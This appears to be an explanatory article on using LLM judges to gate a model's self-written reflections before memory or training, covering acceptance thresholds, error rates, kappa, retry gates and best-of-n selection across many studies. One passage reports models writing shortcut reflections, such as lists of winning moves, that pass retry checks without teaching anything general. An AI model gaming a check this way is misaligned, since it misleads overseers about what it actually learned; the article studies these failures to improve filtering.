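# LLM judges as gates on self-generated reflections, and how the acceptance threshold shapes what a model learns

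## What it means to put a judge between a model and its own reflections

A reflection is text that a large language model writes about its own work, such as a paragraph after a coding task on what went wrong and what to do differently. The term also covers a model's comments on its own behaviour or values, or on a document it has just read. Some systems save reflections as notes for the model to read before its next task, and others train the model on them. A mistaken reflection can then do damage long after the task that produced it, so many systems check reflections before keeping them. The check is often a separate call to a language model, the judge, which scores or approves the reflection.

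### The loop, step by step

1. The model attempts a task or reads a text. If the model is working as an agent, acting through tools one step at a time, the attempt leaves a record of actions and results, known as a trajectory.
2. The model writes a reflection. The request can be very plain. After a failed attempt, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, simply told the model to "Reflect on what went wrong and write a short explanation" that would help next time.
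3. The judge reads the reflection, sometimes with the record of the attempt beside it, and returns a score or a verdict.
4. A gate turns that output into accept or reject. If the judge gives a number, the gate needs a threshold, which is the score a reflection must reach. A gate can also rest on some other test, such as whether a program runs.
5. Accepted reflections go into a memory store or a training set. Rejected ones usually go nowhere.

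Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, applied a rule of this sort to reflections that models wrote about documents from a training corpus. The models commented on each document in light of a constitution, a written statement of values. A judge scored each comment from 1 to 5 on relevance, specificity, grounding in the constitution, and tone, and accepted it if the average was at least 4 and no score was 2 or lower. But the researchers used the judge earlier in the process than in the loop above, to improve their prompts and to choose which model would write the reflections. The judge accepted 95.4% of the chosen model's output on a trial set of 5,000 documents, and that model then wrote 51.4 million reflections for training. The paper doesn't describe any judge checking each of those reflections.

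*Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) describes a memory system for an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software. A judge scores candidate lessons on abstraction, reusability, actionability and faithfulness before the system promotes them to general rules. The system sends low-scoring candidates back for rewriting.

### Two reflections on one attempt

Suppose an agent has to repair a sales report that loses most of the sales made on the last day of each month. It first suspects time zones and converts every timestamp, and the same two tests fail as before. Then it notices that the date filter stops at midnight at the start of the last day. It moves the end point to the start of the next month, and both tests pass. Here is an invented reflection that deserves acceptance:

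> I first blamed time zones and converted every timestamp, but the same two tests kept failing. The fault was in the filter, which cut off at the start of the last day. Moving the end point to the start of the next month fixed both tests. If a date range loses records on its final day, I should check the end point first.

And here is one, also invented, that a judge should reject:

> The missing sales came from mixed time zones. Timestamps near midnight landed in the wrong month, and converting them to a common zone restored the totals, as the passing tests confirmed. When records vanish near a date boundary, always normalise time zones first, because boundary errors start there.

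The false reflection reads at least as well as the true one. It names a cause, explains the mechanism, cites evidence and ends in a rule. But the record shows that the conversion changed nothing. A judge that sees only the text has little basis for telling the two reflections apart. If it also has the record, it can catch the error by checking which change came before the passing tests. Knowing that the attempt succeeded doesn't help, since both reflections describe a success.

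*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces real errors to this gap. A run typically comes with one label, success or failure, which does not show which of its many actions mattered. In one case from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a lamp task ends, according to a stored rule, once the object sits beside the lit lamp. The run that produced the rule contradicts it, and an agent that followed the rule failed a task it could solve without memory.

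A language model classified 355 failures of this type, all on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. It attributed 70 of them (20%) to a wrong item in memory. Almost half (171) had no visible link to any memory item, so bad lessons are one cause among several.

### Where the practice came from

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the usual reference point for stored reflections, divides the work among three roles. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third model writes a reflection based on both. The reflection goes into a memory, usually of one to three reflections, that the actor reads on its next try. The model itself never changes. With this set-up, an agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over repeated trials.

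In Reflexion, the evaluator judges the attempt, but the reflection goes into memory unjudged. One reflection that Shinn and colleagues print would have been awkward to judge. The agent failed to examine a mug with a desk lamp, then wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second try it went to desk 1, picked up the mug first, switched on the lamp and succeeded. The location seems to have helped, and the advice about the order was irrelevant, but a judge would have had to accept or reject the two together.

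Reflexion also provided early evidence that reflecting without a dependable signal can make a model perform worse. On 50 hard programming problems in Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% without reflection and 68% when it wrote tests, ran them and reflected on the results. When it reflected without tests, it solved only 52%, because it could not tell whether its current program was right and kept making harmful edits.

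In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning on a set of questions, kept only the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and trained the model on it. They then repeated the cycle. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, their model scored 72.5%, about level with a model 30 times larger (73.0%). They state their assumption that reasoning which reaches the right answer is better reasoning. This is often true, but with five options to choose from, a model can also reach the right answer by luck, in which case the filter keeps bad reasoning.

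Training a model to imitate only those of its outputs that passed a gate is generally called filtered fine-tuning. It is also called rejection sampling fine-tuning, which *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) applied to mathematics problems. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the common recipe, which is to generate several outputs for each prompt, rank them with a reward model (a model trained to predict a quality score), keep the best and fine-tune on those. It adds that the practical details, such as how to choose the prompts and the reward model, are poorly documented.

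A system can also train on the reflections themselves. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this without a quality gate. Their agent attempted software repairs and wrote a reflection on each attempt, and they trained it only on the text of the reflections. The small model Qwen3.5-4B improved from 44.2% to 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real repair tasks, so reflections can help a model without a judge filtering them. Light and colleagues still name choosing which interpretations to keep as the next challenge, since training could also reinforce "plausible but mistaken explanations". Other methods, including *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), have the model try again with the reflection in view and learn from the result.

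### What a training update does

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers. In each step of this kind of training, the model predicts each word of a text (strictly, each token, which is a word or a piece of one) from the words before it. The software measures how much probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, then makes an update, which is a slight shift in the parameters that makes the text more probable. If the model gave "end point" a 20% chance after the words "check the", it might give it 21% after the update. One update has very little effect, but thousands of them change what the model tends to write and, for an agent, what it tends to do.

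This procedure doesn't test whether the text is true. The false reflection about time zones would teach the model a habit just as the true one would, though a different one. A text that the gate rejects has no effect on the model because it never enters the training set. Whoever chooses the texts therefore has a large influence on which habits the model learns.

Light and colleagues changed only the instruction for writing reflections, so that after a success the model also considered how it could have solved the task more directly. After training, this agent used 11.7% fewer tokens and 13.1% fewer turns than the agent with the standard instruction. The training contained no explicit penalty for length.

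Filtering has a similar effect when a model imitates a stronger one, though the training texts are then trajectories rather than reflections. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) trained one model on another's recorded repair runs. The trained model solved 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified when it learned from both successful and failed runs, and 30.9% when it learned from only the successful ones, which were half as much data. The best result, 32.2%, came from keeping the failed runs but having an LLM critic mark the harmful steps, which the training then skipped.

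A grader's verdicts on a few answers can change how a model handles similar questions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more or less likely according to a reward. Their models answered factual questions or said "I don't know", and a grader's verdict on each answer set the reward. On twelve of the 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the capital of a state that no longer exists. Yue and Vance set the verdicts on those twelve answers by hand and left the rest alone. They then tested the model on other former states whose capitals it had known before training. It refused to answer for 5% of them when all twelve answers had been accepted, and for 90% when all twelve had been rejected. The experiment didn't involve reflections, but it isolates the effect of accept-or-reject decisions unusually well.

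### Measuring a judge by counts

We can measure how good a judge is by counting the good and bad reflections it accepts. A reflection is good if its account of the attempt is correct and its lesson holds in the situations it names, and bad otherwise. In an invented batch of 1,000 reflections, 300 are good, and the judge accepts 270 of those and 210 of the 700 bad ones.

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
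| Accepted | 270 | 210 | 480 |
| Rejected | 30 | 490 | 520 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Five figures follow from the table:

- The **acceptance rate**, written α, is the share of all reflections that the gate accepts: 480 out of 1,000, or 48%.
- The **true-accept rate** (TPR, for "true-positive rate") is the share of good reflections that it accepts: 270 out of 300, or 90%.
- The **false-accept rate** (FPR, for "false-positive rate") is the share of bad reflections that it accepts: 210 out of 700, or 30%.
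- **Precision** is the share of accepted reflections that are good: 270 out of 480, or about 56%.
- **Youden's J** is the true-accept rate minus the false-accept rate: 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

The judge accepts nine in ten good reflections and rejects most of the bad ones, but 44% of the reflections it accepts are bad because bad reflections outnumber good ones to begin with. If only 100 of the 1,000 reflections were good, the same judge would accept 90 good ones and 270 bad ones. Precision would drop to 25%, while the true-accept rate, false-accept rate and J would stay the same.

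J measures how well a judge separates good reflections from bad ones. A judge that accepted 48% of reflections at random would accept 48% of the good and 48% of the bad. Its J would be zero, and its precision would be 30%, the same as the unfiltered batch. A judge with a negative J accepts bad reflections at a higher rate than good ones, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that in reinforcement learning such a grader drives the model towards the wrong objective. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) expresses J as one minus the false-accept rate minus the share of good items rejected. Here that gives 1 − 0.3 − 0.1, again 0.6.

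A formula in *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a work on evaluating LLM judges, connects these figures. If g is the share of reflections that are good, then

α = TPR × g + FPR × (1 − g).

With the counts above, the acceptance rate is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.48. If the model improves until 40% of its reflections are good, the acceptance rate rises to 54%. The share of good reflections has risen ten points but the acceptance rate only six, and the ratio of the second gain to the first, 0.6, is J. A team that watches only the acceptance rate will therefore underestimate any real improvement.

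Assuming a false-accept rate of 30% is not especially pessimistic. Slinko and colleagues checked their critic against 444 steps they had labelled by hand. It marked only 28% of the harmful steps as harmful, so the other 72% would have stayed in the training data.

The same term can refer to different error rates in different papers. Shinn and colleagues report a "false positive" rate of 16.3% for the tests their agent wrote on one set of Python problems, and 1.4% on another. They mean the share of passing programs that were wrong, which is one minus precision. For the invented judge, that share is 210 out of 480, or 44%, while its false-accept rate is 30%.

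## What the gate tests: later success, the text itself, or nothing

A gate can test a reflection by having the model retry the task with the reflection in its context and accepting the reflection if the new attempt succeeds. Other gates compare the reflection with a known answer or ask a judge to assess it, and some methods have no gate. Each choice lets different mistakes through. Most of the evidence in this section comes from studies of reflections themselves, but hardly any of the experiments change only the gate.

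### Trying again with the reflection in view

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* builds a retry into every round of training:

1. The model attempts a task and receives a reward and a short message, for instance that it fell into a hole. Reinforcement learning updates the model on this attempt.
2. If the reward is below a threshold τ, which the researchers set to 1 (full marks), the model writes a reflection. It has the failed attempt, the feedback and any stored reflection in front of it.
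3. The model attempts the task again, reading only the task and the new reflection.
4. The second attempt's reward also becomes the reflection's reward, and reinforcement learning updates the model on both texts.
5. If that reward is greater than τ, the reflection goes into memory, where it can inform later reflections.
6. If the reward is greater than zero, the model also learns to imitate the second attempt with the reflection removed from its input. It should then manage without a reflection when people use it.

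The second attempt therefore has to score higher for its reflection to be stored in memory than for the attempt itself to be imitated. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, a partly right answer receives a reward equal to its word overlap with the correct one, if that overlap is at least 0.3. An answer that scores 0.3 can be imitated, but its reflection isn't stored.

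Both printed versions of the algorithm store a reflection only when the reward is greater than τ. Since τ is 1 and rewards cannot exceed 1.0, this rule, taken literally, would store nothing. The code presumably stores a reflection when the reward is at least τ, since removing the memory changed four of six results. This evidence is fairly weak, because the changes ranged from a loss of 0.08 to a gain of 0.04 and the two games in the study have only 100 test puzzles each.

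The games are Sokoban, where the player pushes a box onto a target, and FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into a hole. The researchers didn't tell the models the rules. In Sokoban, Qwen3-4B scored 0.06 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.87 after the full method. The full method also raised its score from 0.86 to 0.94 in FrozenLake and from 0.45 to 0.56 on HotpotQA. Olmo-3-7B also scored higher with the full method on all three tasks, but only rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in Sokoban.

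Reflection accounts for only part of the improvement in Sokoban. In one comparison, the researchers kept the second attempt but replaced the reflection with the record of the first attempt and a general instruction to do better. Qwen3-4B still reached 0.59, so the second attempt and the imitation of successes explain more than half of its gain. Olmo-3-7B reached only 0.06 under the same conditions.

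None of these comparisons removes the gate while keeping the reflections, so they can't show how much the filtering helps. The filtering may also miss some bad reflections. Olmo-3-7B did slightly better at Sokoban without the memory (0.24) than with it (0.20). The researchers suggest that early, inaccurate reflections may have persisted in the memory, and any that did had passed a retry.

The model reflects only on failures because training became unstable when it initially reflected on every attempt, including successful ones. It sometimes wrote shortcuts that guaranteed success on the current puzzle but were useless on others. A list of the winning moves, for example, would pass a retry every time. Restricting reflection to failures makes such shortcuts harder to write, but a model can sometimes work out the solution from a failed attempt and write that down.

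### Rewarding only the reflection

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* also trains on the attempts, which makes it hard to isolate the value of the reflections. Bensal and colleagues reward only the words in the reflection, and only if the retry succeeds. They use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several outputs for the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

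One test was Countdown, in which a model combines a few given numbers to reach a target. Qwen-2.5-1.5B got 6.0% right on the first try before training and 34.9% after it. With a reflection and a second try, its accuracy rose from 10.2% before training to 45.0% after. On a test of calling software tools correctly, a trained 7-billion-parameter model reached 77.3% with a second try, just above an untrained model ten times its size (76.6%).

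The gains on the first try are surprising because the model hasn't written a reflection yet. Bensal and colleagues think that learning to reflect improved the models' reasoning in general. Another possible explanation is that a reflection on an arithmetic puzzle may contain the solution, so rewarding the reflection would be close to rewarding the answer.

A lesson meant for new tasks needs to be tested on more than one task. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) train a reflector model to read another model's attempts at three or five tasks and write new instructions for it. The reflector's reward is the second model's average success when it replays the same tasks with the new instructions. Advice that fits only one task will usually get a lower reward than advice that helps with all of them. The reflector could still overfit to the whole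 batch, so its prompt includes an instruction to write for future tasks.

They then tested the reflectors on kinds of task left out of training. The trained reflectors produced better instructions than the untrained one in 11 of 12 comparisons. On ALFWorld tasks that involve cooling an object, for example, the success rate was 49.2% with a trained reflector and 42.4% with the untrained one. Each success rate is for the best of ten sets of instructions, chosen by their scores on the evaluation tasks, so all the rates are somewhat inflated.

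Batch size may affect how well a trained reflector transfers to a new environment. Shalev and colleagues tested reflectors trained on MiniHack, a collection of small grid worlds, in ALFWorld. The one trained on batches of five beat the untrained reflector on four of six task types, while the one trained on batches of three did worse on all six. They attribute this to sparser rewards, because a small batch of hard tasks often produces no successes, and when every candidate fails, GRPO gets no training signal.

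### What a retry can miss

Of the two reflections on the sales report in the previous section, the false one attributes the error to time zones. An agent that reads it and tries again might convert the timestamps, see the tests fail, find the faulty date filter as it did before, and pass. A gate based on the retry's result would then accept a reflection that had only wasted time. The same gate could reject the true reflection if the agent fixed the filter but broke something else.

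*ReflectEvo* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that suggest how often a retry can succeed by luck. Before any training, Llama-3-8B answered 30.2% of LogiQA's logic questions correctly. A second try raised this to 36.2% when the model wrote a reflection first, and to 38.8% when it didn't. On three other tests, the scores with and without a reflection differed by no more than two points. Many of the retries that succeeded after a reflection would probably have succeeded without one, and a retry gate would have accepted the reflections that preceded them.

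LogiQA makes this especially easy because each question has four options. A model that learned only that its first choice was wrong and guessed among the other three would reach about 53% total accuracy.

The error rates of a retry gate follow from how often retries succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of retries after a bad reflection and 70% after a good one. The gate's false-accept rate is then 40% and its true-accept rate is 70%, so its Youden's J is 0.3. If 30% of all reflections are good, only 43% of the accepted ones will be good.

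If the gate ran eight retries instead of one and required at least five to succeed, it would accept about 81% of the good reflections and 17% of the bad ones, which more than doubles J. This would take eight times as many attempts, and it would not stop a reflection that passes by giving away the answer.

Wrong rejections can be just as common. In the data that Li and colleagues collected from small models, only 13.93% of the second answers were correct, so a retry gate would have rejected about six reflections in seven. Many of those were no doubt bad, since they found in a sample of mathematics problems that even a tiny error in a reflection could lead to a wrong answer. But a weak model can also fail to carry out good advice, and the result of the retry doesn't distinguish the two cases.

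### Agreement with a known answer

If a critique ends with its own answer, the gate can check that answer without a separate retry. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had models solve mathematics problems, critique their own solutions and finish each critique with a final answer. A critique entered the training set only if that answer was correct, regardless of whether the original solution was. The set therefore included critiques that corrected mistakes as well as ones that confirmed correct solutions.

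This keeps luck in a separate attempt from affecting whether a critique passes, but the filter still checks only the critique's conclusion. A critique can misdiagnose the error and still reach the right number, and a critic that approves every solution will pass whenever the solution is right.

The mix of correcting and confirming critiques is therefore worth watching. Wang and colleagues held the number of correcting critiques at 1,000 and varied the number of confirming ones. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 60.8% over four tests with no confirming critiques, 61.7% with 500 and 60.2% with 3,000. The scores in between went up and down, so the evidence for any exact ratio is weak.

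The method did help overall. That model averaged 58.5% before training and 59.1% after training on an equal number of its own correct solutions instead of critiques. A 1.5-billion-parameter model barely improved, from 42.0% to 42.5%.

Wang and colleagues also had the 7-billion-parameter model correct another model's answers to the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition. Seven answers were right before revision, six after the untrained critic revised them, and ten after the trained critic did.

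### A judge's choice among successes

A judge can also choose among reflections that have already passed an outcome test. Li and colleagues kept the reflections that led to a correct second answer, then had GPT-4o choose the better of two. They compared this with training that used only the outcome test.

Two of the variants train the model to imitate the successful reflections and the answers that followed, either together or in separate stages. The other two use direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of texts and makes the preferred text more likely relative to the other. One of these pairs a reflection that led to a correct answer with one that didn't, while the other pairs two reflections that both led to a correct answer and uses GPT-4o to choose between them. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy on its second try, after a reflection, for logic questions (LogiQA), competition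 mathematics (MATH), short Python programs (MBPP) and mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-bench).

| Training | LogiQA | MATH | MBPP | BIG-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 16.0% | 45.8% | 51.0% |
| Imitation, one stage | 43.8% | 23.6% | 29.6% | 71.2% |
| Imitation, two stages | 49.4% | 14.5% | 42.4% | 45.4% |
| Pairs: correct over incorrect | 41.8% | 15.2% | 48.8% | 63.0% |
| Pairs: GPT-4o's choice | 39.2% | 14.8% | 47.4% | 59.6% |

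The two imitation variants use the same gate, but their BIG-bench scores differ by almost 26 points. How a model trains on the accepted reflections can evidently matter more than which gate accepted them. On LogiQA, all four variants score below the 53% expected from guessing among the remaining options.

The last two rows give the fairest comparison between outcome and judge because they use the same training method. Pairs based on the outcome led to better results on all four tests, by 0.4 to 3.4 points, and on all three tests that Li and colleagues report for another model, Mistral-7B. But GPT-4o had a harder task because it compared only reflections that had already passed the retry. Its choices could therefore add only information that the outcome didn't provide, and the experiment doesn't show how well it would have done as the sole gate.

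Wang and colleagues compared a judge's scores with outcomes more directly in a second stage of training, which used rewards instead of a gate. GPT-4o scored the reflections in a model's reasoning from 0 to 10, using a rubric like those described in the next section. A 1.5-billion-parameter model levelled off at about 42–44% on AIME 2024 when the only reward was either GPT-4o's score or the correctness of the final answer, and peaked near 49% when both were used. The judge's score alone was about as useful as the outcome alone. The benefit of combining them is less certain than the peak suggests, because the finished model scores 44.2% in the paper's main results.

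### Training on every reflection

Light and colleagues' method has no quality gate and no retry. Their agent writes four reflections after each repair attempt, successful or not. The only checks are mechanical, such as discarding reflections that are empty or cut off at the length limit.

They compared this with their own adaptations of the gated methods, all starting from the same small model (44.2% on SWE-bench Verified before training):

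| Method | What decides which reflections count | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* | success of the retry | 45.6% |
| Self-critique (Wang and colleagues) | success of the revised repair | 46.8% |
| GRPO | no reflections | 48.0% |
| Light and colleagues | nothing | 49.2% |

The method without a gate solved 246 of the 500 tasks, 18 more than the method that rewarded a reflection only after a successful retry. This challenges the idea that reflections need filtering but doesn't settle the matter. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and the methods differ in much more than their gates. The adapted version of *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* also trains the agent to imitate its successful second attempts, while Light and colleagues train only on reflections. Light and colleagues' description of the adapted version doesn't mention the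 memory or the separate reward for first attempts. The simplest experiment is still missing, which would pass the same reflections through a retry gate before the same training.

Several results from Light and colleagues help explain why unfiltered reflections can work. The agent often ran its own tests during the repair, so it already had good evidence. When the researchers withheld the final verdict from the model as it wrote its reflections, the score was again 49.2%.

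The researchers also had GPT-6 Astra label the individual steps of recorded attempts as correct or incorrect, then checked which steps became more likely after training. After ten updates, training on reflections had made 32% of the correct steps and 21% of the incorrect ones more likely. GRPO had made about 45% of each more likely. Training on reflections seems to have favoured correct steps, even though nobody had checked whether the reflections were true.

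Another advantage is that the model can still learn from failed attempts. Light and colleagues trained separate copies of the model on single tasks that it had failed 64 times out of 64. After 40 updates, the copies solved one of these tasks in 1.75% of attempts and another in 3.29%. These rates are tiny, but GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails. A retry gate would also have accepted no reflections until one led to a success.

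The content of a reflection may still matter. In a smaller experiment, Light and colleagues gave certain parts of the reflections extra weight in training. After one update, the model succeeded in 50.6% of its attempts at the training problems when all words counted equally, 54.4% when corrections counted double, and 54.2% when evidence counted double. A gate that favoured reflections with specific corrections and evidence might therefore help, although the experiment only reweighted passages and did not reject any reflections.

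Light and colleagues call the lack of a quality filter a limitation. They don't report what share of the reflections were correct. A gate would have little to remove if 90% were correct, but it would need to remove most of the training text if only 30% were.

### When only a judge is available

A retry needs a repeatable task and a way to recognise success. Shalev and colleagues point out that many real tasks offer no second chance. A chess opponent won't replay the same moves, and a cook can't reuse ruined ingredients. Wang and colleagues note that their filter needs correct answers, which are scarce in many fields.

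For reflections on values or documents, there may be no task to retry and no agreed answer to compare against. The only automatic options are then to use a judge or to accept every reflection. Bensal and colleagues likewise suggest using a larger model as the judge when nobody can define a clear check for success.

Even when a retry is possible, it can take far more computation than a judgement. In Light and colleagues' study, a single software repair attempt can take up to 100 turns, while a judge needs only to read the reflection and the record. A judge can also catch faults that a retry would not reveal, such as a "lesson" that just lists the winning moves. But a judge can also let through reflections that are persuasive but false.

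Li and colleagues' system normally used the correct answer to decide whether the model's first try needed a reflection. In one small experiment on LogiQA, they had Llama-3-8B make that decision itself. Accuracy dropped from 43.8% to 32.8% for the one-stage imitation variant. The other three variants changed by less than 1.5 points, and the two-stage variant gained slightly, reaching 50.2%. However, the model was judging short answers, and to judge a reflection it would also have to check the explanation.

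## How a judge's scores become an accept or reject decision

A judge often scores a reflection on several qualities, and the gate has to combine those scores into one accept or reject decision. Minder and colleagues describe in detail such a gate for reflections on documents. Most of the evidence on other decision rules comes from gates on answers, training examples and agent steps.

### Eight scores and a floor

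The judge scores four qualities from 1 to 5. The gate requires a mean of at least 4 and no score of 2 or lower, and the researchers call the second requirement a floor rule. The writing model produced every reflection twice, once in the first person and once in the third, so the gate considers eight scores and accepts or rejects the pair together.

Here are three invented score sheets. Each cell gives the first-person score, then the third-person score.

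| Sheet | Relevance | Specificity | Grounding | Tone | Mean | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 3 | 4.13 | accept |
| B | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 3.75 | reject |
| C | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 4, 2 | 5, 5 | 4.50 | reject |

Sheet C has the highest mean and fails only because a score falls below the floor. The judge's instructions require a grounding score of 2 or lower when a document contains something like hate speech and the reflection cites no article of the constitution. Suppose the third-person version on sheet C left out its citation. The gate would then reject a usable first-person version because of a fault in the third-person one, even though the main training runs used only first-person versions.

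The floor is there because high scores can make up for low ones in an average. A reflection that missed the point in both versions might score 1 for relevance twice and 5 for everything else. Its mean would be exactly 4, so it would pass without the floor.

But a floor also makes the gate more sensitive to stray errors. If the judge had a 1% chance of wrongly giving a good reflection 2 or lower on each score, and these errors were independent, the floor would reject about 8% of good reflections.

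### How well the judge matched human reviewers

Six of the paper's co-authors wrote 120 reviews of 83 reflections, and each review gave an accept or reject verdict. The researchers then revised the judge's prompt about 50 times, with help from an AI agent, to bring the judge's verdicts closer to the reviewers'. Agreement reached about 80%, and Cohen's κ (kappa) rose from 0.37 to 0.55.

Cohen's κ measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If p₀ is the share of items on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each of them accepts, then

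κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Raw agreement makes a judge look better than it is when most items are good. Suppose the reviewers accept 90 of 100 reflections. A judge that accepts all 100 agrees with them 90% of the time, but its κ is zero. A second judge also accepts 90, including 85 that the reviewers accepted. It agrees with the reviewers on those 85 and on 5 rejections, which again makes 90%. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. The second judge accepted half of the ten bad reflections, which the 90% figure doesn't show.

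When the judge and the reviewers accept the same share of items, κ equals Youden's J, calculated with the reviewers' verdicts as the truth. For the real judge, agreement of 80% and a κ of 0.55 imply chance agreement of about 56%, which is consistent with both the judge and the reviewers accepting about two-thirds of the reflections. If so, the judge would have accepted roughly 85% of the reflections that the reviewers approved and 30% of those that they rejected.

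All of these figures are uncertain. The same prompt could give values of κ about 0.13 apart on different runs, and the reported gain was only 0.18. With only 83 reflections, sampling error adds roughly ±0.2. The reviewers also kept adding reviews while the prompt was changing, and Minder and colleagues call the calibration figures illustrative.

### One gate, different acceptance rates

The researchers then froze the judge and used it to choose a writing model from four candidates. An AI agent revised a separate prompt for each candidate, guided by the judge's scores. Each candidate then wrote reflections on the same 5,000 documents, which the researchers had sorted by a safety score from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful).

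| Writing model | Mean score | Accepted, all documents | Accepted, safety score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4.50 | 95.4% | about 91% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 4.47 | 93.4% | 84–86% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.42 | 90.6% | 84–86% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 4.38 | 88.8% | 77% |

The best and worst models' mean scores differ by only 0.11, but the judge rejected the worst model's reflections more than twice as often. The source text matters at least as much as the model. The judge accepted 96–98% of each model's reflections on benign documents. A corpus with more violence would therefore have a lower acceptance rate, even with the same judge, rule and writing model.

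The 95.4% may also overstate how good the winner is. The agent had revised each prompt until its reflections scored well with this judge, so the acceptance rate partly measures how well the prompt was tuned to the judge.

The paper doesn't describe filtering individually the 51.4 million reflections that Qwen then wrote for training. At the trial's rejection rate, about 2.4 million of them would have failed the rule. The researchers trained other models on these reflections, so they weren't self-generated. The study therefore documents how to build a judge for reflections, but it doesn't test what happens when a model trains on its own accepted reflections.

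### Fixed thresholds and fixed fractions

Other systems use quite different rules, and some of these settle the acceptance rate in advance.

| Rule | What it accepts | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | everything that scores high enough | drifts |
| Best k of n | the k highest scores in each group of n | fixed at k/n |
| Pairwise choice | the better of two | fixed at half, if the judge must choose |
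| Averaged scores | everything with a high enough average | drifts, but with less random noise |
| Step-by-step judging | every step not marked as harmful | drifts |
| Evidence-locked choice | one answer per question | fixed, though the judge's influence varies |

A fixed threshold is the simplest rule to run on a large dataset because each item can be accepted or rejected without comparing it to the others. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns pretraining documents into instruction-answer pairs and keeps those that a small judge scores 4 or 5 out of 5. *DKL* (2026) kept only question-answer pairs that scored 10 out of 10, which were 74% of the pairs from one book and 68% from another.

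The same threshold can also be lenient with one judge and strict with another. *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026) compared several judges that read a video's metadata and decided whether to keep it. At a threshold of 0.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 93.5% of the suitable videos with 19.9% precision, and Qwen3.6 found 85.1% with 29.8% precision. These figures imply that Claude accepted about 65% more videos than Qwen. A team that replaces its judge therefore needs to set the threshold again.

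Scores often bunch together, which makes a threshold hard to adjust finely. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) filters individual tokens out of training text. For one of its scores, raising the threshold slightly removed more than 70% of the tokens. The researchers switched to ranking the tokens in each sentence and varying the percentage they removed.

*RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) accepts a fixed fraction of the reflections themselves. Its agent researches a question and writes a long report, then writes eight candidate reflections on one of its attempts. A judge scores each candidate for accurate diagnosis (40% of the total), specificity (30%), and scope and balance (30%). The judge can see how another judging step graded the attempt, but the reflecting model can't. Only the highest-scoring candidate in a valid format goes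 into memory, so the acceptance rate is at most one in eight. All eight scores still affect training, because reinforcement learning uses them as rewards.

This rule has no minimum score. If all eight reflections are bad, one of them still enters the memory, and if seven are good, six good ones stay out. A fixed threshold with a perfect judge would accept none in the first case and all seven good ones in the second.

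The weighted total doesn't set a minimum score for each quality either. A reflection that scored 0.4 for diagnosis and 1.0 for the other two qualities would total 0.76, beating one that scored 0.9 for diagnosis and 0.6 for the others, which would total 0.72. A well-written reflection with a poor diagnosis could therefore be the only one accepted. Adding a minimum for diagnosis would prevent this, but it would let the acceptance rate drift.

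To choose the best of a group, a judge must also be able to tell apart answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Perfect choices would have improved on random picks, and picking GPT-5's highest-scoring answer achieved only 21% of that improvement. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so two-thirds of the comparisons between answers to the same prompt were ties.

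In the same data, about 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between prompts, and 26% was between answers to the same prompt. A fixed threshold on such scores would mostly select prompts that tend to get good answers. If a reflection judge's scores varied the same way, the lessons in the training set would come mostly from easy tasks.

### Asking which of two is better

A gate can avoid most ties by asking the judge to compare two texts directly. When Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs of answers, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. However, in a stricter test with four answers and a limited token budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

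A judge comparing two texts can pick a winner even when they are about equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges gave competing answers average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale. When the same judges had to pick a winner, they often changed their pick when asked again.

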